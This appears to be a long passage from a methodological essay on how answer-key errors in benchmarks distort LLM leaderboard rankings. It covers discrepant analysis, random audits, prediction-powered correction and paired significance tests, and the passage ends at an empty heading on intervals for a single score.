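Epidemiologists call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, and they argued over it in the 1990s, when laboratories were starting to test for chlamydia by copying and detecting the bacterium's DNA. The older method, growing the bacterium in cell culture, missed many infections, so a DNA test that found them appeared to give false positives. To judge the new tests fairly, researchers ran a further test on the samples where the two methods disagreed, and changed the culture result if the further test contradicted it.

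Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticized the practice in 1996 and 1997. Because researchers retested only the disagreements, a retest could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the new test's apparent accuracy could only rise. The retest was also often another DNA test, which might make the same mistakes as the first. *Bias in the evaluation of DNA‐amplification tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony, 1998) is a short reply that reuses the title of Hadgu's article. Defenders of the practice had a reasonable point, because trusting culture alone also biases the results, sometimes by more.

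The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its advisers about the problem in 1998 and later sided with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". In the guidance's example, 51 of 220 people have the disease. The new test and an imperfect older one disagree on 9 people, and researchers retest those 9 with a method that is always right.

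| New test | Compared with the older test | After retesting the 9 | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Share of all results that match | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Both sides of the dispute could cite this table. Retesting moves specificity closer to its true value, as the defenders would expect, but it moves sensitivity further away, because both tests missed the same 6 sick people and nobody retested them. Both tests also wrongly flagged the same healthy person. The FDA adds that even replacing the retest with a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

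The practice continues. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, published in 2021, describes how researchers in Fiji retested only the samples where a new chlamydia test and an established one disagreed, and took the majority of the three results as the truth.

### Safeguards and rules for repair

The FDA advises researchers to use the best available method on at least some of the cases where the tests agree. For a benchmark, this means checking a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. In the example with 1,000 items, 894 were never checked. Suppose experts check 200 of these at random and find 4 wrong keys. They would estimate that about 18 of the 894 keys are wrong, with a 95% interval of 7 to 45. The model matched the key on all 894, so it gets undeserved credit for each wrong key, and its repaired score is about 1.8 percentage points too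 high.

Zhou and colleagues advise maintainers to send flagged items to several reviewers instead of reviewing whole benchmarks again. This is a sensible use of most of the effort, but maintainers also need the same random sample to guard against errors in items that were not flagged.

If reviewers know that every item on their list is suspect, they have a reason to expect errors, even when the answer key and the models' answers are hidden from them. Mixing the random sample into the flagged items prevents this.

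The rules for changing items should also be in writing before anyone sees how they affect the scores. Otherwise an auditor who wants a certain model to do well could drop the ambiguous items it fails and keep the ones it passes. The FDA gives similar advice for medical studies, where an expert panel may have to define what counts as having a disease. The panel should do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects samples. A workable set of rules for a benchmark is:

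| What the reviewers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| One right answer, different from the key's | Correct the key and rescore every model |
| A right answer that is missing from the options | Add it and run every model again, or drop the item |
| Two options with the same meaning, one of them in the key | Accept both |
| Several defensible answers that conflict | Drop the item, or rewrite it and run every model again |
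| No agreement among the reviewers | Keep the item, mark it as disputed, and report scores with and without it |

The options in a multiple-choice question may not include the right answer. In a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Land and Bikel found a question that asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but the key says 150 and 240 is not an option. In a multiple-choice version of another mathematics benchmark, they found a question with two options that give the same coordinates and differ only by a space.

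Every change should produce a new version of the key, with a public list of the old answers, the new answers and the reasons. The list would also help the makers of later benchmarks that copied the items. For example, one question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it lands, and its original answer was 209.1 metres. The ten-option version in the MMLU-Pro benchmark gave 198.7 metres as the correct answer, although 209.1 was among the options. According to Land and Bikel, another benchmark, JudgeBench, then inherited the mistake.

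Automatic audits are cheap enough to repeat for each version of the key. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of SALUS at about 3.3 cents per item, or roughly $51 for the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set. Anyone who reports a score should name the version of the key used, and a leaderboard should rescore all its models whenever the key changes, because scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

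## Producing a corrected ranking

A ranking can be improved without repairing the whole key. A few hundred checks are often enough to tell which of two models is ahead, and some methods need no checks. The methods differ in how much work they take, whether they give scores or only an order, and how they go wrong.

### Rescoring on a repaired key

Maintainers who have corrected a key can rescore every stored answer and sort the models again. Correcting the key takes more expert time than the other methods, but anyone can then use it to score later models. Errors that nobody reviewed can still leave a model's score too high.

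That bias may not affect a ranking. Suppose the maintainers review every item on which at least one of ten models answers differently from the key. The remaining key errors are then on items where all ten models gave the key's wrong answer. These errors inflate every model's score by the same amount, so the gaps between scores are still correct. Before ranking an eleventh model, the maintainers need to check the items on which it is the first to answer differently from the key. Otherwise, it may lose points for correct answers.

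The cancellation is partial if maintainers review only the most suspicious items, because some models will have repeated more of the remaining errors than others.

### Ranking by inferred accuracies

A latent class model requires no expert time. The analyst fits it to the response matrix and sorts the AI models by estimated accuracy. If the matrix holds only 1s and 0s, the analyst sorts by *a*, the accuracy on sound items, because the matrix doesn't show how often an AI model was right where the key is wrong.

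Shared mistakes can push the best model down such a ranking. The mirror-image solution, in which most raters are worse than chance, can reverse the ranking. This happened when Vossler and colleagues ranked 19 models on MMLU-Pro from the marks of two AI judges. Under one choice of prior, the software estimated that a judge approved 84% of the wrong answers and 63% of the right ones. The resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.89 with the true order, and the usual convergence checks showed almost no sign of this. A prior requiring judges to approve right answers more often than wrong ones removed the problem. An easy extra safeguard is to include an old, weak model and check that it ranks near the bottom.

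Vossler and colleagues also recommend relaxing the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, to see how much the ranking changes. On GPQA, the relaxed rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with the original. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation dropped to 0.77, which is a good reason to get some trusted answers.

### Adding a correction from a random audit

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combined a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of predictions. In one example, they estimated how much Amazon rainforest had disappeared. They had satellite-based predictions for many parcels of land, and trusted labels for a few, mostly from field visits. They needed 21 labels to establish that there had been any deforestation, compared with 35 without the predictions.

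On a benchmark, the marks under the existing key take the place of the predictions. For each item, let *d* be model A's mark minus model B's mark under the key, and let *D* be the same difference under the right answer. The correction is *D* − *d*. On an item with a key error it depends on what the two models answered:

| A's answer | B's answer | *d* | *D* | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The key's wrong answer | −1 | 1 | 2 |
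| Right | Another wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The key's wrong answer | Another wrong answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Same as B's | Same as A's | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two models reverses the signs. Experts find the right answers to *n* random items out of *N*, and then

corrected gap = average of *d* over all *N* items + average of (*D* − *d*) over the *n* audited items.

Survey statisticians have long known this method as the difference estimator. The average correction from a random sample is unbiased no matter how the key's errors are distributed or how many mistakes the models share, so the method needs none of the assumptions behind a latent class model.

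It does have random error. If the question is only which model is better on these *N* items, the first average has none, because it covers every item. All the uncertainty comes from the second. With *s* for the standard deviation of the corrections,

standard error = *s* × √(1/*n* − 1/*N*).

For a claim about all questions of the same kind, the squared standard error also includes the variance of *D*, divided by *N*, to account for the choice of the *N* items. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar two-part formula for checked and unchecked samples that don't overlap.

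Suppose the correction is 1 or −1 on 3% of items and averages close to zero. Then *s* is √0.03, or about 0.17. On a very large benchmark, auditing 200 items leaves a standard error of 1.2 percentage points from the correction alone. The 95% interval is then about 2.4 points either side, which is too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes 1,200 audited items, or 750 if the benchmark has only 2,000 items and the claim is only about those.

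The old key is still worth using. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of items, a 200-item audit that ignored the key would have a standard error of 2.2 points and would need more than three times as many items to match the corrected estimate. If the key is very bad, this advantage can disappear. In that case, a refinement called power tuning reduces the weight of the key's marks, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The same paper notes that most versions of the method assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Auditors who use earlier results to choose the next item need a version designed for that.

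Once experts have recorded the right answers to the sampled items, an analyst can use that single audit to correct every model's score and every gap between models, as long as the models' answers were saved. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to whole rankings and gives each model a set of possible ranks instead of a single one.

### Checking only the items where two models differ

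Most of the items checked in a random audit can't affect the gap between two models. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, showed that dividing the data into groups and sampling each group separately can make estimates considerably more precise. For the gap between two models, the obvious groups are the items they answered identically and the items they answered differently.

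Under exact-match grading, two models that give the same answer get the same mark. That holds for the existing key, a corrected key or any other key, so *d*, *D* and the correction are all zero. The gap depends entirely on the other group:

true gap = (disputed items A got right − disputed items B got right) / *N*.

Suppose A and B differ on 12% of 2,000 items, which is 240. All the non-zero corrections are among them. If there are 60, as in the example above, checking a random 100 of the 240 gives a standard error of 0.46 points, slightly better than 750 checks spread over the whole benchmark. Checking all 240 leaves no sampling error, and it settles the order on that test set:

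| | Under the key | Under the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 92 | 104 |
| Only B is right | 100 | 90 |
| Neither is right | 48 | 46 |
| A's lead | −0.4 points | 0.7 points |

The right-hand column does not use the answer key. If both answers to an ambiguous question are defensible, the checkers credit both, and the question does not affect the gap between the models. Answers that differ only in form, such as "$7" and "$7.00", count as the same, which also removes many grading errors from the comparison. The method does not reduce the checking needed for essays and other long answers, because two models almost never write the same one.

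This method rechecks only the items where the two models' answers differ. On the other items, both models gave the same answer, so their scores change by the same amount whether or not that answer is right, and the difference between the scores is unaffected. Discrepant analysis is similar, but it rechecks the items where a model's answer differs from the key.

The method can't give either model's accuracy because it doesn't show how many of the 1,760 answers A and B share are right. A's accuracy could be anywhere from 5.2%, if none are right, to 93.2%, if all are. B's is always 0.7 points lower. To estimate both accuracies, experts can check a random sample of the shared answers. If 95% of the shared answers are right, checking 200 gives each estimate a standard error of about 1.3 points. This sampling adds no uncertainty to the gap between the models.

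For a group of leading models, the experts check every item on which the models don't all agree. How many items that is depends on how the disagreements overlap. If every two of five models differ on 12% of 2,000 items, the experts check 240 items if all five models give different answers whenever they disagree, and 600 if only one model ever differs from the rest. With ten models the maximum is 1,200, and a random audit starts to look more attractive. The experts should record the right answer to each item, not just which model won, so that when a new model arrives they need to check only the items on which it differs from an answer all the earlier models gave.

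Checkers must not know which model gave which answer. In the example, A leads by 14 items, and each item wrongly credited to B instead of A changes the lead by two, so eight such errors among 240 verdicts would put B ahead. Careless mistakes that affect both models equally mostly shrink the lead, but when a checker favours one model, the mistakes all help that model. Checkers should therefore see the answers in random order, without the key or any wording that identifies the model. The same applies to AI reviewers, which may favour answers from their own model family.

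### Combining checked and unchecked items in one model

A latent class model can also use trusted answers. The analyst fixes the right answer on the checked items, leaves it unknown on the others, and fits the model to both groups together. The checked items identify the mirror-image solution, and the unchecked ones add information about how the AI models agree.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, SSME. It uses the probability that each classifier assigns to each answer, not just the answer it picks. Like Dawid–Skene, it uses EM, and it estimates the joint distribution of those probabilities for each true answer, so it doesn't have to assume that the classifiers err independently.

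The researchers compared several methods on tasks with known answers, using 1,000 unchecked items and 20, 50 or 100 checked ones. AutoEval is a version of the prediction-powered correction. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracies, in percentage points.

| Task | Checked items | Checked items alone | Dawid–Skene | AutoEval | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical outcomes in hospital | 20 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
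| | 100 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 20 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| | 100 | 3.3 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Topics of news articles | 20 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| | 100 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Molecules that inhibit SARS-CoV | 20 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

With 20 checked items, SSME has a much lower error than AutoEval. With 100, AutoEval has the lower error on two of these four tasks, and SSME's error has hardly changed. SSME's remaining error is mostly bias from an imperfect statistical model, and a few more checked items don't outweigh 1,000 unchecked ones. AutoEval's error is mostly random and keeps falling as the audit grows.

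SSME can also be less accurate than using the checked items alone. On an image task with nine classes and 20 checked items, its standard version had an error of 8.8 points, against 6.6 for the checked items alone. Modelling the distributions differently reduced the error to about 2.7 points. The method also needs the models' probabilities, which many commercial developers don't release.

Errors in estimated accuracy affect a ranking less if they are the same for every model, but often they aren't. One task used seven classifiers to detect toxic comments. Three, trained in the ordinary way, were really about 92% accurate, and three trained with a technique called IRM were 88% to 89% accurate. Averaged over repeated trials, Dawid–Skene gave first place to an IRM classifier that was really fourth, three points behind the leaders. Shared mistakes among the IRM classifiers would explain this.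 SSME ranked the three ordinary classifiers highest, but it estimated their average lead over the IRM group at 1.6 points when it was really 3.5.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* compares a mixed model with the prediction-powered correction in simulations where experts had checked 10% of the items. Both were close to unbiased, and the mixed model had the smaller overall error. However, the simulated data followed the mixed model's assumptions, which gave it the best possible conditions. The paper recommends the prediction-powered correction when a random checked sample exists and only an overall rate matters, and a latent class model when the analyst also needs probabilities for individual items.

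*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) handles fallible graders differently, by building the grader's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. These rates can differ between parts of the benchmark.

### Tests against a trusted order

The best tests of corrected rankings deal with AI graders that make mistakes rather than with faulty answer keys. Both produce some wrong marks, so the problem has the same form.

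Vossler and colleagues had two fairly weak AI judges mark the answers of 19 models without seeing the official answers. They then compared the rankings from several methods with the ranking under the official answers. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with that official ranking, followed by the share of models whose true rank lay inside the method's 95% interval.

| Benchmark | Average of the two judges | Latent variable model, no trusted answers | Prediction-powered correction, 5% of answers checked |
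|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.92, 13% | 0.92, 89% | 0.77, 89% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.77, 23% | 0.79, 74% | 0.79, 90% |

On GPQA, the correction made the ranking worse. The benchmark has only a few hundred questions, so a 5% audit covers fewer than 30, and the correction added more random error than the bias it removed. But its intervals reflected the uncertainty much more accurately than those of the plain average. An unbiased correction from a small audit can still rank models poorly, especially when the bias is similar for all the models and would have cancelled out when they were compared.

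The trusted orders have weaknesses too. The one for GPQA depends on the benchmark's own answer key. The one for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, came from AI judges that re-graded the answers using a reference solution.

Correction matters more when a grader favours particular models. In another test on GPQA, Vossler and colleagues altered the judges' marks so that 80% of the wrong answers from a judge's own model family were marked right. The correlation for the plain average fell to 0.68. A latent variable model that allowed for the favouritism reached 0.81.

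Agent leaderboards offer a more realistic case. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalysed 1,302 recorded attempts by four agents at web tasks. Experts and two weaker verifiers, an automatic functional check and the language model GPT-4o-mini, had judged each attempt. The functional check rejected 42% of the attempts that the experts judged successful, and GPT-4o-mini passed 18% of those they judged failures. Each weaker verifier reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts put GPT-4o first, while the experts' put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. This error is less serious than it may seem, because the experts' verdicts put the top two agents only 1.1 points apart before any reweighting, at 33.9% and 32.8%.

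Huang then used attempts that had both a weak verdict and an expert one to predict the experts' verdict from the weak one. Before this calibration, one verifier's estimate of the average success rate was 8.6 points too low and the other's was 7.9 points too high. Afterwards, both were within 0.1 points of the experts' 27.8%. The predictions also improved in all eight combinations of a verifier and an agent left out of the calibration.

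That is good evidence for the average, but not for the order. If each verdict is pass or fail, and the calibration replaces every pass with one probability and every fail with a lower one, all the agents' scores on a given benchmark change by the same rule. The corrected ranking on that benchmark therefore keeps the verifier's order, mistakes included. Changing the order requires a separate correction for each agent, like the one from a random audit.

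*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used 100 human labels and many AI judgements to rank three versions of a production system at Amazon. A live experiment with customers confirmed the ranking, and daily sales rose by about 4%. A random guess would order three versions correctly one time in six, so one success is encouraging but weak evidence. On a public benchmark, adding AI judgements to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the same reduction as 18 more annotations would have given.

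### Choosing a route

The expert time needed differs greatly. For the two models and 2,000 items in the running example, it would be roughly as follows:

| Route | Items to check | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired key | Every item where either model departs from the key, and a random sample of the rest | A public leaderboard that will keep adding models |
| Latent class model | None | A first look, and deciding what to check |
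| Random audit with correction | 750 for a standard error of 0.5 points | Scores for many models at once |
| Checked and unchecked items in one model | 20 to 100 | Very expensive checks, when the models' probabilities are available |
| Disputed items only | 240 | A close contest between a few models |

A buyer choosing between two finalists should check the disputed items, because no other method gives an exact answer with so little work. The operators of a leaderboard with 50 models can't do that for every pair, but they can use one random audit to correct all the scores and then check the disputed items among the top three or four models. Those checks also find errors in the answer key, which helps repair it.

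A latent class ranking shouldn't be the only basis for an important decision. If it doesn't match the ranking under the answer key, the experts should review the items on which the two competing models differ.

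## How large a gap must be before it means anything

A leaderboard ranks one model above another even when the gap could easily be luck. The noise floor is the gap below which the data can't show which of two models is better. Correcting the answer key reduces one source of this noise. The others are the choice of items, variation in a model's answers and inconsistent grading.

### The items that decide a comparison

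Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 items. Both match the answer key on 820 items, and neither matches it on 75. Only A matches it on 60 and only B on 45, so A scores 88.0%, B scores 86.5%, and the gap is 1.5 points.

Only the last 105 items separate the two. If A and B were equally good, each of these deciding items would be as likely to favor one as the other. McNemar's test (1947) gives the probability that 105 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 45. That probability is about 17%, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. Analysts usually approximate the probability when there are at least 25 deciding items and calculate it exactly when there are fewer. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does this when it uses the test to compare ways of detecting AI-written text.

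An interval is more informative than a probability. With *b* and *c* for the two counts of deciding items and *N* for the size of the test,

standard error of the gap = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

Here the gap is 1.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.5, so A could be well ahead of B or slightly behind it.

Current practice draws heavily on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic that recommends working from item-by-item differences like these instead of comparing two separate scores. The scores of A and B have standard errors of 1.03 and 1.08 points. Combining them as if the models had taken different tests gives the gap a standard error of 1.49 points, almost 50% more than the paired figure. Pairing reduces the standard error because models tend to fail on the same hard items, and it requires no extra data. In a hypothetical example from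 the paper, one model trails on two of three benchmarks, but its lead on the third is the only gap that chance can't easily explain.

A reader who has only the published scores can't count the deciding items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. For A this gives 1.03 points, very close to the exact figure. The rule overestimates the error for two models that seldom disagree, such as two versions of the same system.

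An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the test may have been too small to tell. The smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

2.8 × √(share of deciding items / *N*).

In the example, the smallest true gap the test can reliably detect is 2.9 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against using this figure as a significance threshold, and here an observed gap of only 2.3 points would be significant. The formula is for planning a test and for interpreting a result of "no significant difference". An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points would take about 3,700 items, if the models kept disagreeing at the same rate. Miller calculated that 969 items would be enough for a gap of 3 points and suggested that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

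Some benchmarks now publish the smallest gap they can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026) describes a twelve-language benchmark with a 322-item test set, on which any two of the top five fine-tuned systems disagree about 3.6% of the time. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap among these systems is 3.6 points, but the largest actual gap is 2.8. Two such systems disagree on only about 12 items, so one would have to win 11 of the 12 to pass an exact test at that level. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems on single languages because each language has only about 26 items.

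### Items that come in groups

These formulas treat every question as independent. In many benchmarks, though, several questions concern one passage, or one problem appears in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

Miller measured how much the standard error of a model's score rises on real benchmarks when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, where each problem appears in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, it rose by only about 10%.

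To correct the standard error of a gap, the analyst starts with the difference between the two models' marks on each item. When both models fail on a hard passage, their marks cancel out, so the correction may be smaller than for a single score. The analyst subtracts the average gap from each difference, adds up the results within each group, squares the totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by *N*. If every group has *m* items and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For example, if the 1,000 items form 200 groups of five with a correlation of 0.25, the standard error rises from 1.02 to 1.45 points, and the interval for A's lead widens to between −1.3 and 4.3.

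### Variation between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model will usually get different scores if it takes the same test twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models in twelve set-ups, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and in several set-ups the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points or more. Two equally good agents, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, would score at least 3 points apart about one time in six.

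Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero is a poor way to remove variation between runs. In theory the model then always picks the most likely next word, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points, because the software that runs the models isn't fully repeatable. The change can also alter what the test measures. One model's average success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller also advises against it because a model that would get an item right 60% of the time may get it right always, or never, at temperature zero. Averaging over runs can remove the variation between runs, but not this added variation between items.

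More runs help detect smaller gaps. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed, just as it does the number of items.

If each model answered each item once, the standard error of 1.02 points calculated above already includes variation from both the runs and the choice of items, so adding run-to-run variation would count it twice. Averaging each item's marks over repeated runs reduces the variation from runs but not the variation from the choice of items. Suppose 60% of the variance in the example comes from the runs. Five runs per model would then reduce the standard error from 1.02 to 0.74 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 0.65. If the gap stayed at 1.5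 points, its interval with five runs would be 0.1 to 2.9, which just excludes zero. Wang found that runs typically contribute more of the variance than the choice of items, so averaging is often worth doing.

The opposite mistake is to report only the spread between runs. That spread shows how much a model's score would vary if it took the same test again, but not how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on 32 web applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 0.001 apart in average grade, while each varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the run noise alone makes their order meaningless. Gaps of 0.05 and more stand out from that noise, but *EvoWeb* points out that its figures don't account for the choice of applications.

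### Variation between judges

A language model that grades answers adds some noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges compare the answers of ten models with a fixed reference answer, and repeated every judgement ten times at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts on about 5% of repeated comparisons. This had little effect on its ranking. The same model came first every time, and the same models made up the top three and the top five.

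To estimate how many neighbouring models on the leaderboard the data could separate, Ayyagari then resampled the prompts 20,000 times, drawing one of the ten verdicts for each prompt. Two neighbours counted as inseparable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples.

| What varies | Inseparable neighbours, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) | Inseparable neighbours, AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) |
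|---|---|---|
| Prompts and verdicts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Verdicts only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many neighbouring models unresolved, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. For a fixed judging budget, adding new prompts therefore reduces the uncertainty more than repeating old ones. The counts also depend on how close the ten models are, so they don't apply to other leaderboards.

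Changing the judge affects the ranking more than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of the model pairs in opposite orders, although some answers had been cut off at a length limit and the judges may have treated those differently. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every judge. Disagreement between judges is a bias, and adding prompts won't reduce it.

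Single verdicts are much less stable than rankings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose between two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority, and the two judges agreed on 76% of the tasks. It took 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The responses were close in quality by design, and their order changed between trials, so some of the instability may come from a preference for whichever response came first. Still, the items that decide a ranking are often close calls too, and one verdict on each is weak evidence.

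### Wrong keys among the deciding items

So far we have assumed that the key is right. Suppose now that it is wrong on 21 of the 105 deciding items. Correcting one of these errors changes the lead by two items if the model marked wrong was actually right, and by one if both models were wrong. In the worst case, correcting all 21 errors moves the gap by 42 items, or 4.2 points.

The actual change in the gap depends on which model the errors favoured. The table assumes that whenever the key was wrong, the model that didn't get the point was right.

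| Wrongly keyed items that gave A the point | Wrongly keyed items that gave B the point | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | −2.7 points |
| 15 | 6 | −0.3 points |
| 11 | 10 | 1.3 points |
| 0 | 21 | 5.7 points |

If the two models repeat the key's mistakes equally often, the errors split roughly evenly between them and the gap barely changes. A split of 15 to 6 or worse, enough to put B ahead, would then happen only about 4% of the time. But if A has learned the key's error patterns and B hasn't, such a split is quite likely.

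A larger test doesn't reduce the bias from key errors that favour one model. With 10,000 items of the same quality, only A would be marked correct on 600 and only B on 450, and the interval for the gap would shrink to between 0.9 and 2.1 points. An analyst who looked only at that interval would declare A the winner. But the key would be wrong on about 210 of those 1,050 items, and in the worst case those errors could still shift the gap by 4.2 points.

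The full worst case is slightly larger, because the key may also be wrong on some of the 75 items where neither model was marked correct. Correcting the key on one of those items changes the gap by one item if exactly one model gave the right answer.

A published error rate is a poor substitute for checking the deciding items. An analyst who knows only that *e* is 5% can't rule out that all 50 wrong keys are among the 60 items that only A scored on. The worst-case error in the gap is then 10 points, which would make almost any gap between good models impossible to interpret.

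### A threshold for BIRD

Zhou and colleagues replaced the worst case with a probable one when they asked how far the BIRD leaderboard can be trusted. They estimated that 564 of the 1,534 reference queries in the development set are faulty. Correcting one changes the gap between two systems by at most two items. If the changes are independent of one another and average out to zero, the standard deviation of their total is at most

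2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.1 points.

Multiplying by 1.645, for 95% confidence in one direction, gives a threshold of 5.09 points. The leader beats each of the next 20 systems by less than that, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ranking can't reliably separate the leader from them.

The threshold is too strict because it is based on every faulty query changing the gap by two items, and a query on which both systems return the same result doesn't change the gap. The four language models in SALUS disagreed with one another on 30% to 37% of BIRD's items. They may well disagree more often on the faulty items, but even if two leaderboard systems disagreed on half of those, the threshold would fall to 3.6 points.

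Zhou and colleagues call their threshold conservative because similar systems will respond similarly to the same corrections. Chambon and colleagues found that ignoring shared errors on BigO(Bench) overstated the spread of the gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. Nobody has tested whether the same factor applies to BIRD, but if it did, the threshold would be between 1.7 and 2.8 points.

The threshold can be too lenient if the changes don't average out to zero, as assumed. If two systems are equally good on the items the key has right, but one repeats the key's mistakes 14 percentage points more often, then with 37% of the key wrong, that system leads by 37% × 14, or about 5.2 points. It passes the test without being better. A benchmark with ten times as many items would make this worse, because the threshold would drop to 1.6 points while the lead stayed at 5.2.

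The threshold of 5.09 points is hard to defend, because rankings on BIRD's development set and its hidden test set agree more than the model behind the threshold predicts. Zhou and colleagues compared the order of 30 leading systems on the two sets. If small gaps on the development set were mostly noise, as their model implies, Kendall's tau between the two rankings should have been about 0.41, but it was 0.66. They suspect that both sets contain the same kinds of error, which would help the same systems on both. In that case, the errors don't average out to zero. They also accept that their model may overstate the noise, which would mean that the threshold is too high.

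The threshold also doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of items. By Wang's rule, the difference between two systems that score about 80% on 1,534 items has a standard error of 1.0 points, so a gap of less than 2 points would be inconclusive even with a perfect key. This makes much of the order among the top systems doubtful, since they are 1 to 3 points apart.

### Deciding whether a gap is readable

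An analyst with access to the models' answers can settle most cases in six steps:

1. Decide what the claim is about. If it concerns only these items, as with a list of problems that someone needs solved, the choice of items adds no error and only the runs, the grader and the key matter. For a claim about all questions of this kind, the choice of items matters too.
2. Count the deciding items and calculate the paired standard error, with the correction for groups if the items come in groups. With fewer than 25 deciding items, use the exact test. If only the scores are available, use Wang's rule.
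3. If the 95% interval includes zero, report that the order is unresolved and give the smallest gap the test could have detected. More runs will help if the models' answers vary a lot, and otherwise only more items will.
4. If a language model did the grading, have a judge from another developer grade all the answers again. If the leader changes, the gap depends on the judge.
5. Halve the lead, counted in items. If the number of wrong keys among the deciding items could be larger than that, have experts do a blind check of every item on which the two models' answers differ.
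6. Calculate the gap and its interval again from the corrected marks.

Two systems on BIRD that score around 80% and are 3 points apart would pass the third step, because the interval for the gap would be about 1 to 5 points, but they would fail the fifth. The lead is 46 items, so 24 wrong keys could reverse it, and SALUS puts the number of faulty queries at more than twenty times that. By Wang's rule, there would be roughly 250 deciding items and about 180 more that neither system got right. Checking those 430 would show which system is better on this set, regardless of errors in the other 1,100.

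## Confidence intervals for scores and ranks

The confidence interval around a leaderboard score usually accounts only for random variation in which questions were chosen. If a benchmark's makers wrote many sets of similar questions and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the share of all such questions on which the model matches the answer key. Errors in the key make that share a biased measure of the model's true accuracy, so the interval can miss the true accuracy. For example, if 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers all 10,000 questions correctly gets an interval from about 94.6% to 95.4%, which excludes its true accuracy of 100%.

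### Intervals for a single score

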